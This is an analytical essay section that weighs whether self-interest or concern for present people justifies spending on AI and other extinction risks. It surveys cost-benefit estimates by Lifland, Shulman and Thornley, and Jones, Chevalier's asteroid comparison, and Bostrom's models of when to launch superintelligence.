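Alexander also claims that concern for future people rarely changes what anyone should do. To find a case where it does, he has to invent a choice between certainly lifting 1 billion people out of poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people in his example. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only present people would value each option at 100 million lives, while a longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war. But nobody has a way to lift that many people out of poverty for certain.

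Alexander's more realistic example concerns money. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves about 7,000 expected lives in a world of 7 billion. Saving 7,000 people through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell would cost about $30 million. If the cut in risk also cost $30 million, someone who counts only present people would be indifferent between the two, while a longtermist would prefer to cut the risk. Alexander doubts that this matters in practice, because nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities and $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction. If so, reducing the risk is the better purchase on either view.

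Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, checked this by estimating what it costs to save one life when only present people count:

| Way of saving lives | Cost per life | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk in general | $125 to $1,250 | A proposed fund's target: a 0.01% cut for $100 million to $1 billion |
| Reducing AI risk | $375 | $3 billion over 30 years to cut a 10% risk by a hundredth |
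| Improving animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as global health, in equivalent human lives |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | $1,000 | A published estimate of about $104,000, made 100 times more optimistic |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion to cut a 40% risk of 5 billion deaths by a hundredth |
| Global health, such as mosquito nets | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

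Reducing AI risk ranks first or close to it, but Lifland thinks these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he treats them all as roughly equal. Someone who counts only present people would then have no strong reason to put reducing extinction risk ahead of helping chickens or fighting malaria. He had suspected this, because it would be a strange coincidence if also caring about every future generation left one's priorities unchanged.

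The figures are fragile. Lifland assumed a cost a hundred times lower than his source's for pandemics, but only ten times lower for nuclear war. Applying the hundredfold reduction to both would bring nuclear war down to $125 per life saved, less than the figure for AI. One commenter pointed out that the range in the top row is what a funder hoped to achieve, not evidence that any project achieves it. Another added that most people now alive will die of other causes within a century, which reduces the number an effort can save.

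Lifland's method also shows how high the AI risk must be for AI safety to save lives as cheaply as global health. His figure of $375 per life assumes a 10% risk. At 1%, the same spending saves a tenth as many people, so each life costs $3,750, and at about 0.8% the cost reaches the $4,500 it takes to save a life through global health. Nanda's threshold of 1% is therefore about right for a donor choosing between AI safety and mosquito nets. For the parent's brother, at 0.01%, a life costs $375,000, and the nets are more than eighty times better. Estimates well above 10%, like some of those from 2026, would favour AI safety more strongly. Growth in spending weakens the case for AI safety, since later donations buy less. One commenter guessed that once a field has absorbed tens of billions of dollars, returns could be ten to a hundred times lower than for the first billion, which could cancel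 the advantage.

Lifland did not accept Alexander's answer to the $30 million example either. He argued that paying $30 million to cut the risk by one in a million is the same rate as paying $3 billion to cut it by 0.01%, which is only three times the upper end of the fund's target. With estimates this rough, he said, nobody can be confident of doing much better. He added that people act on tiny probabilities all the time, since one day's work by an average safety researcher must reduce the risk by less than one in a million.

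Alexander responded that the calculation does not answer any question people actually have. He argued that an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone she loves and giving chickens bigger cages will not do the arithmetic. The effective altruism movement was not following such calculations either, since it was spending more on global health than on animal welfare and AI combined. A perfect philosopher would have other worries first, such as whether to count the fact that extinction by AI would end all animal suffering. He then said that he is a longtermist because he thinks human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

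Lifland replied that the original post had left this out. He argued that people who recruit someone to spend her career reducing these risks should tell her why they care about them so much, including that extinction is extra bad, if that is part of the reason. His argument is stronger than Alexander's. A person who cares only about people now alive cannot regard extinction as worse than the deaths it involves, so Alexander himself relies on more than the premises he recommends to others.

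But the two disagree less than they seem to. Lifland also wrote that nobody needs longtermism to think society should do more about these risks, and that some of it may be needed only to recommend careers in reducing them honestly. A law costs each voter very little, and a government that cares only about its own citizens can justify a good deal of spending by the usual cost-benefit rules. A career demands far more of one person and barely changes any one family's safety. Lifland writes in a footnote that someone who cared only about herself and her family would probably do better to enjoy the time she has than to spend it on technical safety research.

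### Agreement on means without agreement on goals

In a comment on Alexander's essay, MacAskill agrees that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thinks any agreement between longtermists and everyone else about what to do is "very fragile", and he prefers to promote the goals he holds. People who cut down on meat for their health, for example, may eat less beef and more chicken. That doesn't help someone who wanted them to cut down for the sake of animals, because chickens are small and more of them die for the same amount of meat.

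He gave three ways this could happen with AI. Progress might slow for a decade and the danger recede, and recruits who joined to save their own lives would then leave for something else instead of turning to the next threat to the long-term future. People who care mainly about themselves might want to speed AI up because of how much they could gain from it, including a much longer life. Or AI might do exactly what its makers want and lock in bad values forever, which recruits worried about their own survival would do little to prevent.

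The slowdown has not come, and AI has improved quickly enough since 2022 that danger to people now alive is a more natural reason for concern than when Alexander wrote. One reply to MacAskill was that very few people accept the arguments about AI but choose another problem because they do not care about future generations. That is probably true while estimates of the risk stay around 10%, but it would be less true if they fell to 0.1%. Nanda admits that his own pitch has a related flaw, because a movement that taught people only to reduce risks from AI and pandemics might miss the next great problem.

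How much this counts against the argument depends on whose aims we consider. If the risk fell to one in a million, the parent would be right, given her own aims, to stop supporting expensive precautions and worry about something else, even though MacAskill would lose an ally.

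## How much precaution pays when only present people count

Whether a precaution is worth its cost to a purely self-interested person depends on how much she would pay to make her own death slightly less likely. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. Two calculations apply it to catastrophes that could kill billions, and both can be done without counting future generations. They support far more spending than governments now undertake, but they depend heavily on guesses about how much that spending would reduce the risk.

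### The value of a statistical life

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. This figure measures only how people trade money against small risks, not how much they would accept in exchange for their lives.

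Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing the choices they make. As examples of such choices, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* mentions the extra pay for servicing nuclear reactors or flying new planes, and what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

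The measure starts from self-interest, because a worker who wants more pay for a dangerous job is thinking of his own safety. But an agency applies the same figure to every citizen, and a policy based on it treats citizens impartially while ignoring foreigners.

At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of everyone's death is worth $10 to the parent and $700 million in total to her country of 70 million people. Her brother, who puts his own risk at 0.01%, would pay at most $1,000 to eliminate it. For her 1% risk, the same calculation gives $100,000, which she may not have. Willingness to pay can't keep growing in proportion to the risk, because each additional dollar comes out of something she needs more.

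### A package of precautions for $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent and constant over time, the combined risk is 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would then be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

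They list measures that the US government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and work out its value to Americans as follows:

1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
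2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and each year's delay reduces its value by 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.
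6. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The $400 billion package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if only people alive today count. It costs about $1,200 per person and is worth nearly $2,000. Shulman and Thornley conclude that "even entirely self-interested Americans" have reason to hope for such a policy. That is true of most Americans but not all, because an eighty-year-old has fewer years to gain and high earners would pay much more than $1,200 toward it.

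Several inputs are deliberately cautious, such as the low value of a life, the high discount rate and the assumption that the government pays everything up front. The 0.1-point cut, however, is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but derive neither number from evidence about what each measure achieves. On their cautious assumptions, the package must cut the risk by nearly 0.08 points to pay for itself in benefits to living Americans. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a cut of about 0.03 points would be enough.

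The estimates of risk are also judgements, and the actual risk limits how large the cut can be. If Ord's estimate is right, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about an eighteenth of the decade's risk. If the true risk is a tenth of his estimate, the package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut.

Shulman and Thornley itemise roughly $320 billion in spending. About $300 billion of it is for measures against pandemics and biological weapons, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, yet AI accounts for more than half of the total risk on Ord's estimates. The pandemic measures can also pay for themselves by preventing smaller disasters such as COVID. COVID cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost annually.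 The package is therefore a safer purchase, but it is weaker evidence about how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

Health economists often value a year of life in good health instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the package as a whole would be worth half that and cost more than it is worth, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

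They also point out that other countries would benefit. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points prevents 5 million expected deaths, and fewer than 4% of them are American. The United States is rich and populous enough to justify buying the package alone, but the parent's country is not. With 70 million people, it would save 38,500 expected lives of its own, worth about $137 billion on the same assumptions. Her government could justify paying its share of a joint effort, but it would need to care about foreigners too to justify paying for everything.

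Shulman and Thornley suggest such cost-sharing for a $1 trillion measure, which would be too expensive even for the United States to fund alone. They think this is a better basis for policy than longtermism, which in their view would demand extreme sacrifices from the living.

### A selfish person's budget for AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. His 2024 paper considered whether to develop AI at all, but here he assumes that companies will build it. He begins with COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home. He admits that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

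His model has one representative person who stands for everybody, so that when she spends a share of her income on safety, everyone else does too. She is selfish in what she values, but she does not have to worry that others will leave the bill to her. Her income is *y*. She spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. After about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. She chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

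u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*

Here u(*c*) is her well-being from consumption now, *V* is her well-being over the rest of her life if she survives, and β makes later well-being count slightly less. Future generations do not appear. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs her as much well-being today as it adds to her expected future. If *s* is the share of income that she spends on safety, this condition becomes:

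*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

The left side is safety spending as a fraction of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure. Risk is the chance that AI kills everyone, which he sets at 1%. The value of remaining life is what the rest of her life is worth to her, measured in years of present consumption. If that is $10 million, dividing by average consumption of $56,000 a year gives about 180. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so she would spend almost 2% of her income.

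For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how the risk responds to money. In his baseline, no amount of spending can remove half of the 1% risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the other half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He then varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
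| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part, not half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to the present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row shows the effect of modest concern for the future. Jones adds one future population the size of today's and values each newborn's life at twice that of a forty-year-old. This roughly triples the value of survival and nearly doubles spending. A longtermist would count far more future people.

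Since nobody knows the right parameter values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with starting risks between 0% and 2%. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

### Why some answers are zero

The results of zero spending come from cases where the risk is tiny or money hardly reduces it, rather than from people placing a low value on their lives. In those cases, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the selfish person spends nothing.

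In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. The 0.6 is a removable risk of 0.5% multiplied by the value of a forty-year-old's remaining life, which is about 120 years of consumption because she will have only thirty years left when the danger arrives. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and she would spend nothing. A starting risk of 0.1% would have the same result. Concern for one future population cuts the share of simulations with no spending from 33% to 15%, and allowing risks of up to 10% cuts it to 13%.

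However, these results are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on the danger. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP to his selfish person. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so she would pay about four times what the reduction is worth to her. The discrepancy arises because Jones counts ten years of payments when calculating how much the risk falls, but only one year's lost consumption when weighing the cost against the value of the rest of her life.

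Charging her for all ten years has the same effect on the formula as dividing the risk by ten. The formula then gives 15.8% for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk, the median in the large survey of AI researchers. At a 1% risk she spends nothing, and most of the simulations would give zero too. Adding the one future population would raise her share at 1% to about 5%. So the case for very large spending on purely selfish grounds still holds for people who share the researchers' median estimate. For someone who believes the risk is 1%, as the parent does, whether to spend on this scale at all can depend on concern for future people.

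In his August 2025 slides, Jones repeats the formula and the results, and adds that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. In the version he published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that a representative individual would devote massive resources to safety, and in some cases would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

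Whether $100 billion a year is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it would reduce the risk, and Jones's baseline estimate of that is very pessimistic. It assumes that spending a year of American output, more than $30 trillion, would cut the risk by a quarter. If the risk were 10%, his curve implies that $3 billion would lower it by about 0.0003 percentage points. Lifland, in his comparison with mosquito nets, assumed that the same sum would lower the same risk by 0.1 percentage points, about 300 times as much. Neither figure is based on a measurement, but if Lifland's is right, the early spending is a bargain even for a selfish person who thinks the risk is well below 1%.

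*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who moves computing power from an AI company's customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the baseline, this lowers a 25% probability of catastrophe to 14%, and a 75% probability to 51%. That is more encouraging, though how fast safety research reduces the danger is again an assumption. The model also shows that precaution need not require direct spending. People can instead wait longer for better services, just as they gave up mainly economic activity for safety from COVID.

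### What asteroid defence reveals

Showing that a precaution is worth its cost does not show that governments will fund it. The economist Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that the value of a statistical life reveals what a country will spend to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she tests this with asteroids, which can also threaten everyone at once.

Chevalier estimates that, without any defence, there is about a 2.4 in a million chance each year of an asteroid devastating the United States. NASA has tracked dangerous objects since 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that this work has halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers each American's chance of death by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 expected lives in a population of 340 million. A generous estimate of the programme's cost is about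 $3 billion, or around $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million, the value of the thirty years that a forty-year-old would have left.

Someone who buys a loaf for $2 might have been willing to pay $5, and a government might likewise have been willing to pay more for the safety it got. The figure therefore measures what a life is worth to the government only if further spending would have bought safety at the same rate, as Chevalier assumes. She acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if returns diminish, or if the 2022 mission went better than planners expected, but still thinks spending is probably low.

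Lack of public support does not seem to be the reason. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths it involves, or may be unable to judge whether enough is spent on such unlikely events. The second explanation seems more likely to matter for AI, where even specialists' estimates of the probability differ by factors of thousands.

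Chevalier also stresses that no country captures the full benefit of its own spending. A government can give a COVID vaccine it paid for to its own citizens first, but deflecting an asteroid protects everybody. This tempts countries to free ride, or enjoy protection that others pay for. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, which roughly matches Europe's lower value of a statistical life, and other countries spend almost nothing. She expects free riding to be a harder problem with AI, because a country that leaves precautions to others can also earn money from the technology in the meantime.

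Her evidence is about what people do rather than what they have reason to do. Americans had enough selfish reason to pay for more asteroid defence, but their government did not buy it.

### What is spent now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, the best recent source on philanthropic spending, gives estimates that add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half in both years. These totals exclude spending on AI companies' own safety teams and government institutes.

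By comparison, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). Companies that build AI already spend on that scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though not all of it was for AI.

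Shulman and Thornley's package sets a much lower spending target. Its $10 billion for AI over a decade is $1 billion a year, and philanthropists alone expect to give more than that in 2026. The case for spending a hundred times more on AI safety therefore depends on an estimate of how effective the money would be, since the value of the lives at stake does not settle the question. At $10 million per life, this year's $1.8 billion pays for itself in American lives alone if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by about one in 1.8 million. To pay for itself, spending $310 billion a year would have to lower that chance by about one in 11,000 every year.

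According to the bulletin, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have also been giving for a long time, and AI's growing fame has not yet brought in much money from new donors. We would expect this if people acted from self-interest, since someone who stands to gain $10 from a measure has a reason to vote for it but not to donate to it.

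## When self-interest favours taking the gamble

Precautions take time as well as money, and the time may matter more to someone who expects to die within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. If advanced AI could soon cure those diseases and slow ageing, a person who cared only about her own life might want it quickly, even at some risk that it would kill her. The parent has selfish reasons to pay for safety research, but she may also have selfish ones to oppose a long pause in AI development.

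### Trading growth for extinction risk

Before he asked how much to spend on safety, Charles Jones asked how long a society should keep using a dangerous AI that makes it richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which he published in final form in 2024, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, about five times the usual rate of growth. Each year it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says that he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

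risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth

For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times annual consumption of around $40,000. If AI carries a 1% existential risk each year, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% growth from AI, so people should let the AI run. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times as much. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is already 12%, and they should never start.

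How soon they reach the stopping point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, which on Jones's scale is 7 for a year of life, compared with 6 today.

With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With γ at 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, when they have taken a 2% risk. The size of the population does not affect the calculation, so a selfish person who expected an equal share of the gains would make the same choice.

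In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones then works out the largest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
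|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

On Jones's numbers, if γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a few per cent risk of extinction, because people who already live well have little to gain from consuming more. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, would justify a risk of 25 per cent or more, because each extra year of life is worth about as much as the last. If γ is 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and most of the economic literature assumes a higher γ.

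Jones also tried giving more weight to the distant future. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, this cut the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% when AI did not lengthen life. When AI did lengthen life, it raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This increase assumes that AI must be adopted now or never. Otherwise, someone who cared about later generations could wait for a safer version and still give them the longer lives.

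### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that extinction would be terrible mainly because of the future lives it would prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which leaves those lives out. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which offers nothing worth the danger.

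His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average, roughly the difference between a life expectancy at birth of 73 and a median age a little over 30. Suppose that a successful launch kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in her early twenties, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

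(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true when *x* is below about 97%. If AI instead added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which is true when *x* is below 33%. If all the years after AI were also twice as good as years now, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 67% respectively.

The smaller the risk, the less AI has to extend life for the gamble to be worth taking. At the parent's 1%, launching raises life expectancy if success would add more than about five months to an expected 40 years. At 5%, the median in the large survey of AI researchers, success would have to add about two years. Better cancer drugs might do that without any cure for ageing. So a selfish person who thinks the risk is low should probably choose AI now if the only alternative is no AI ever.

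The 97% figure is much less secure. On LessWrong, a forum used by many people concerned about AI risk, several commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called the 1,400 years arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He also warned that calling a 97% risk acceptable on this basis would be misleading, because the simplest model ignores so much.

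The model ignores the chance that a successful AI would not greatly extend life. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that success brings 1,400 years, and that otherwise people live their usual 40. Expected life after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and the model still recommends accepting a 25% risk of extinction. That recommendation depends on a small probability of an enormous gain, which is also what made Gustafsson and Kosonen's selfish case for longtermism hard to trust.

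Discounting the future removes most of this effect. If a person cares 3% less about each later year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The largest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%. If the chance of the long life is 1%, the largest acceptable risk falls below 1%. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them if they lost, which also suggests that most people value the distant years of a very long life much less than the next few.

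### How long to wait

People can usually postpone the gamble. A patient can likewise postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, but the disease may kill her first. In a 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom describes, waiting raises the chance that a launch succeeds but exposes people to other dangers. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly risk of dying from those dangers.

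A selfish person launches earlier because the other dangers she considers include everything she might die of. Someone who cares only about preventing human extinction considers just the catastrophes that could end humanity before the launch, which are much less likely in any one year.

Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Another year of waiting then helps a person only if a tenth of the risk is more than her chance of dying that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch now would succeed. The point at which waiting stops paying depends heavily on how likely she is to die soon:

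| Chance of dying in the coming year | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the parent, if she is thirty-five and healthy) | 1% |
| 0.8% (the average for everyone alive) | 7% |
| 2.5% (the figure in Bostrom's models) | 20% |
| 10% (someone in her late eighties) | 50% |

The parent, who puts the risk at 1%, is close to indifferent about another year's delay. A year would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is about her chance of dying from something else in that year. Her brother, who puts the risk at 0.01%, gains almost nothing by waiting.

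Bostrom's timing models work in much the same way, with extra features that he adds one at a time. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delays are:

| What the model assumes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
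| Life after AI is also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also lose value as life gets longer | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The last row includes some aversion to risk, since a person who values each extra year less than the one before has less to gain from a gamble. Even so, if the risk starts at 20% or more, the best time to launch is when it is still about 20%.

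The speed of safety research matters as much as these preferences. When research removes 90% of the risk each year, even someone facing a 50% risk should wait less than two years in any of these models, because the risk soon becomes small. When it removes 1% a year and all years count equally, the same person should launch at once, because she would probably die before the risk fell much. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily but slowly. If research achieves nothing and people discount the future by 3% a year, they should never launch at a risk of 50%, unless life afterwards would be much better than now.

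Bostrom's model favours short delays partly because it gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces an average of 40 remaining years. In reality, the risk is low for most of life and rises steeply at the end. The 170,000 daily deaths add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, a third of the rate he uses. At that lower rate, far fewer people die during a delay. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in his basic model goes from eight months to about ten years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 7%. The corrected model still favours some haste, but it mostly doesn't support launching within months.

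### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom also doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects a burst of progress then, which slows as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the technology is five years away, and research removes 5% of the risk each year until it arrives. After it arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, then slows again. The best pause after arrival is about nine months if the risk starts at 20% and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If a person could also choose the arrival date, the best choice at either level of risk would be to have the technology five years sooner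 and then pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means that people should move quickly until the technology exists, then be ready to slow down while they test it and put it into wide use. The advice depends on the burst of progress happening. If researchers learn little from the finished system, or if it is dangerous even under test, a pause at the end would achieve much less than it does in the model, and the earlier speed would have sacrificed some safety.

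He accepts that a real pause might work less well than an ideal one. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, push development into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Enforcing it might require a dangerous concentration of power. He is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to take extra care, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thought no company led by more than a few months.

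Tests can also change the best time to launch. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and tests give imperfect evidence. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

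Rushing to build superintelligence becomes less attractive if people can live longer without it. Bostrom imagines a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting fifty years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today. A commenter on LessWrong agreed that such a treatment would push the best launch date back considerably, but complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely it was. The complaint is fair, especially because weaker AI systems may speed up medical research. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but that the possibility is another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. Another reader proposed cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He thought the technology might already be good enough, but noted that hardly anyone has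 signed up.

### Who gains from haste

People who are old, sick or poor generally gain from an early launch, while people who are young, healthy and comfortable gain from a later one. Age makes little difference when the choice is between now and never. A child with 75 years left could gain from launching at a risk of up to about 95%, and a woman with five years left could gain at up to 99.6%. Their interests conflict over timing because the child can wait twenty years and still expect to enjoy the benefits, but the woman cannot.

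Suppose the risk is now 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the parent's mother is in her late eighties. A launch today would be best for the mother, while waiting well over a decade would be best for the parent. Neither is mistaken about the risk, so a better estimate would not bring them to agree.

Jones points out that poor people also have more reason than rich people to gamble for a much higher standard of living, because extra consumption benefits them more. Bostrom agrees that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. He calculates that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, which might be expected to make them more patient. Poverty and a shorter remaining life therefore tend to go together.

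The people who decide about AI may not share these interests. Bostrom worries about a long series of postponements by decision-makers who are neither very old nor very ill, each with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. At present, launching too soon seems the greater danger. Developers stand to gain money and fame from a launch as well as a longer life, so they have selfish reasons to hurry that their customers lack.

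Partial concern gives the parent reasons both to delay and to hurry. She wants to keep her children safe, and they can wait even longer than she can, but she also wants her mother to live. Bostrom thinks that such ties roughly cancel out across the population, because some old people would delay for their grandchildren's sake and some young people would hurry for their parents' sake. But if people would give up more for their children than for their parents, which seems likely, love of family favours a somewhat longer delay.

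Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the old, sick and poor tend to benefit from haste, giving them extra weight shortens the best delay. An opponent could say that the old are better off because they have already had long lives. Bostrom replies with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to the medicine merely because he has lived less so far.

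The view that a life is complete at about seventy, and that further years add little, would matter more. It would greatly reduce the value of a very long life and give the young a strong claim to delay, because they have not yet had their seventy years. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or more, over two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year for excellent health during the rest. So even very ill old people usually want more life, although the study is not evidence that they would want another thousand years.

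### Impartial concern for people now alive

If a successful AI would have saved nearly everyone who died in a given year, delaying its launch by that year would lead to about 62 million deaths. That is about 0.8% of the 8 billion people now alive, so a person who gives them all equal weight should accept up to about 0.8 percentage points of extra extinction risk to launch a year earlier. The parent, thinking only of herself, should accept about 0.1 points.

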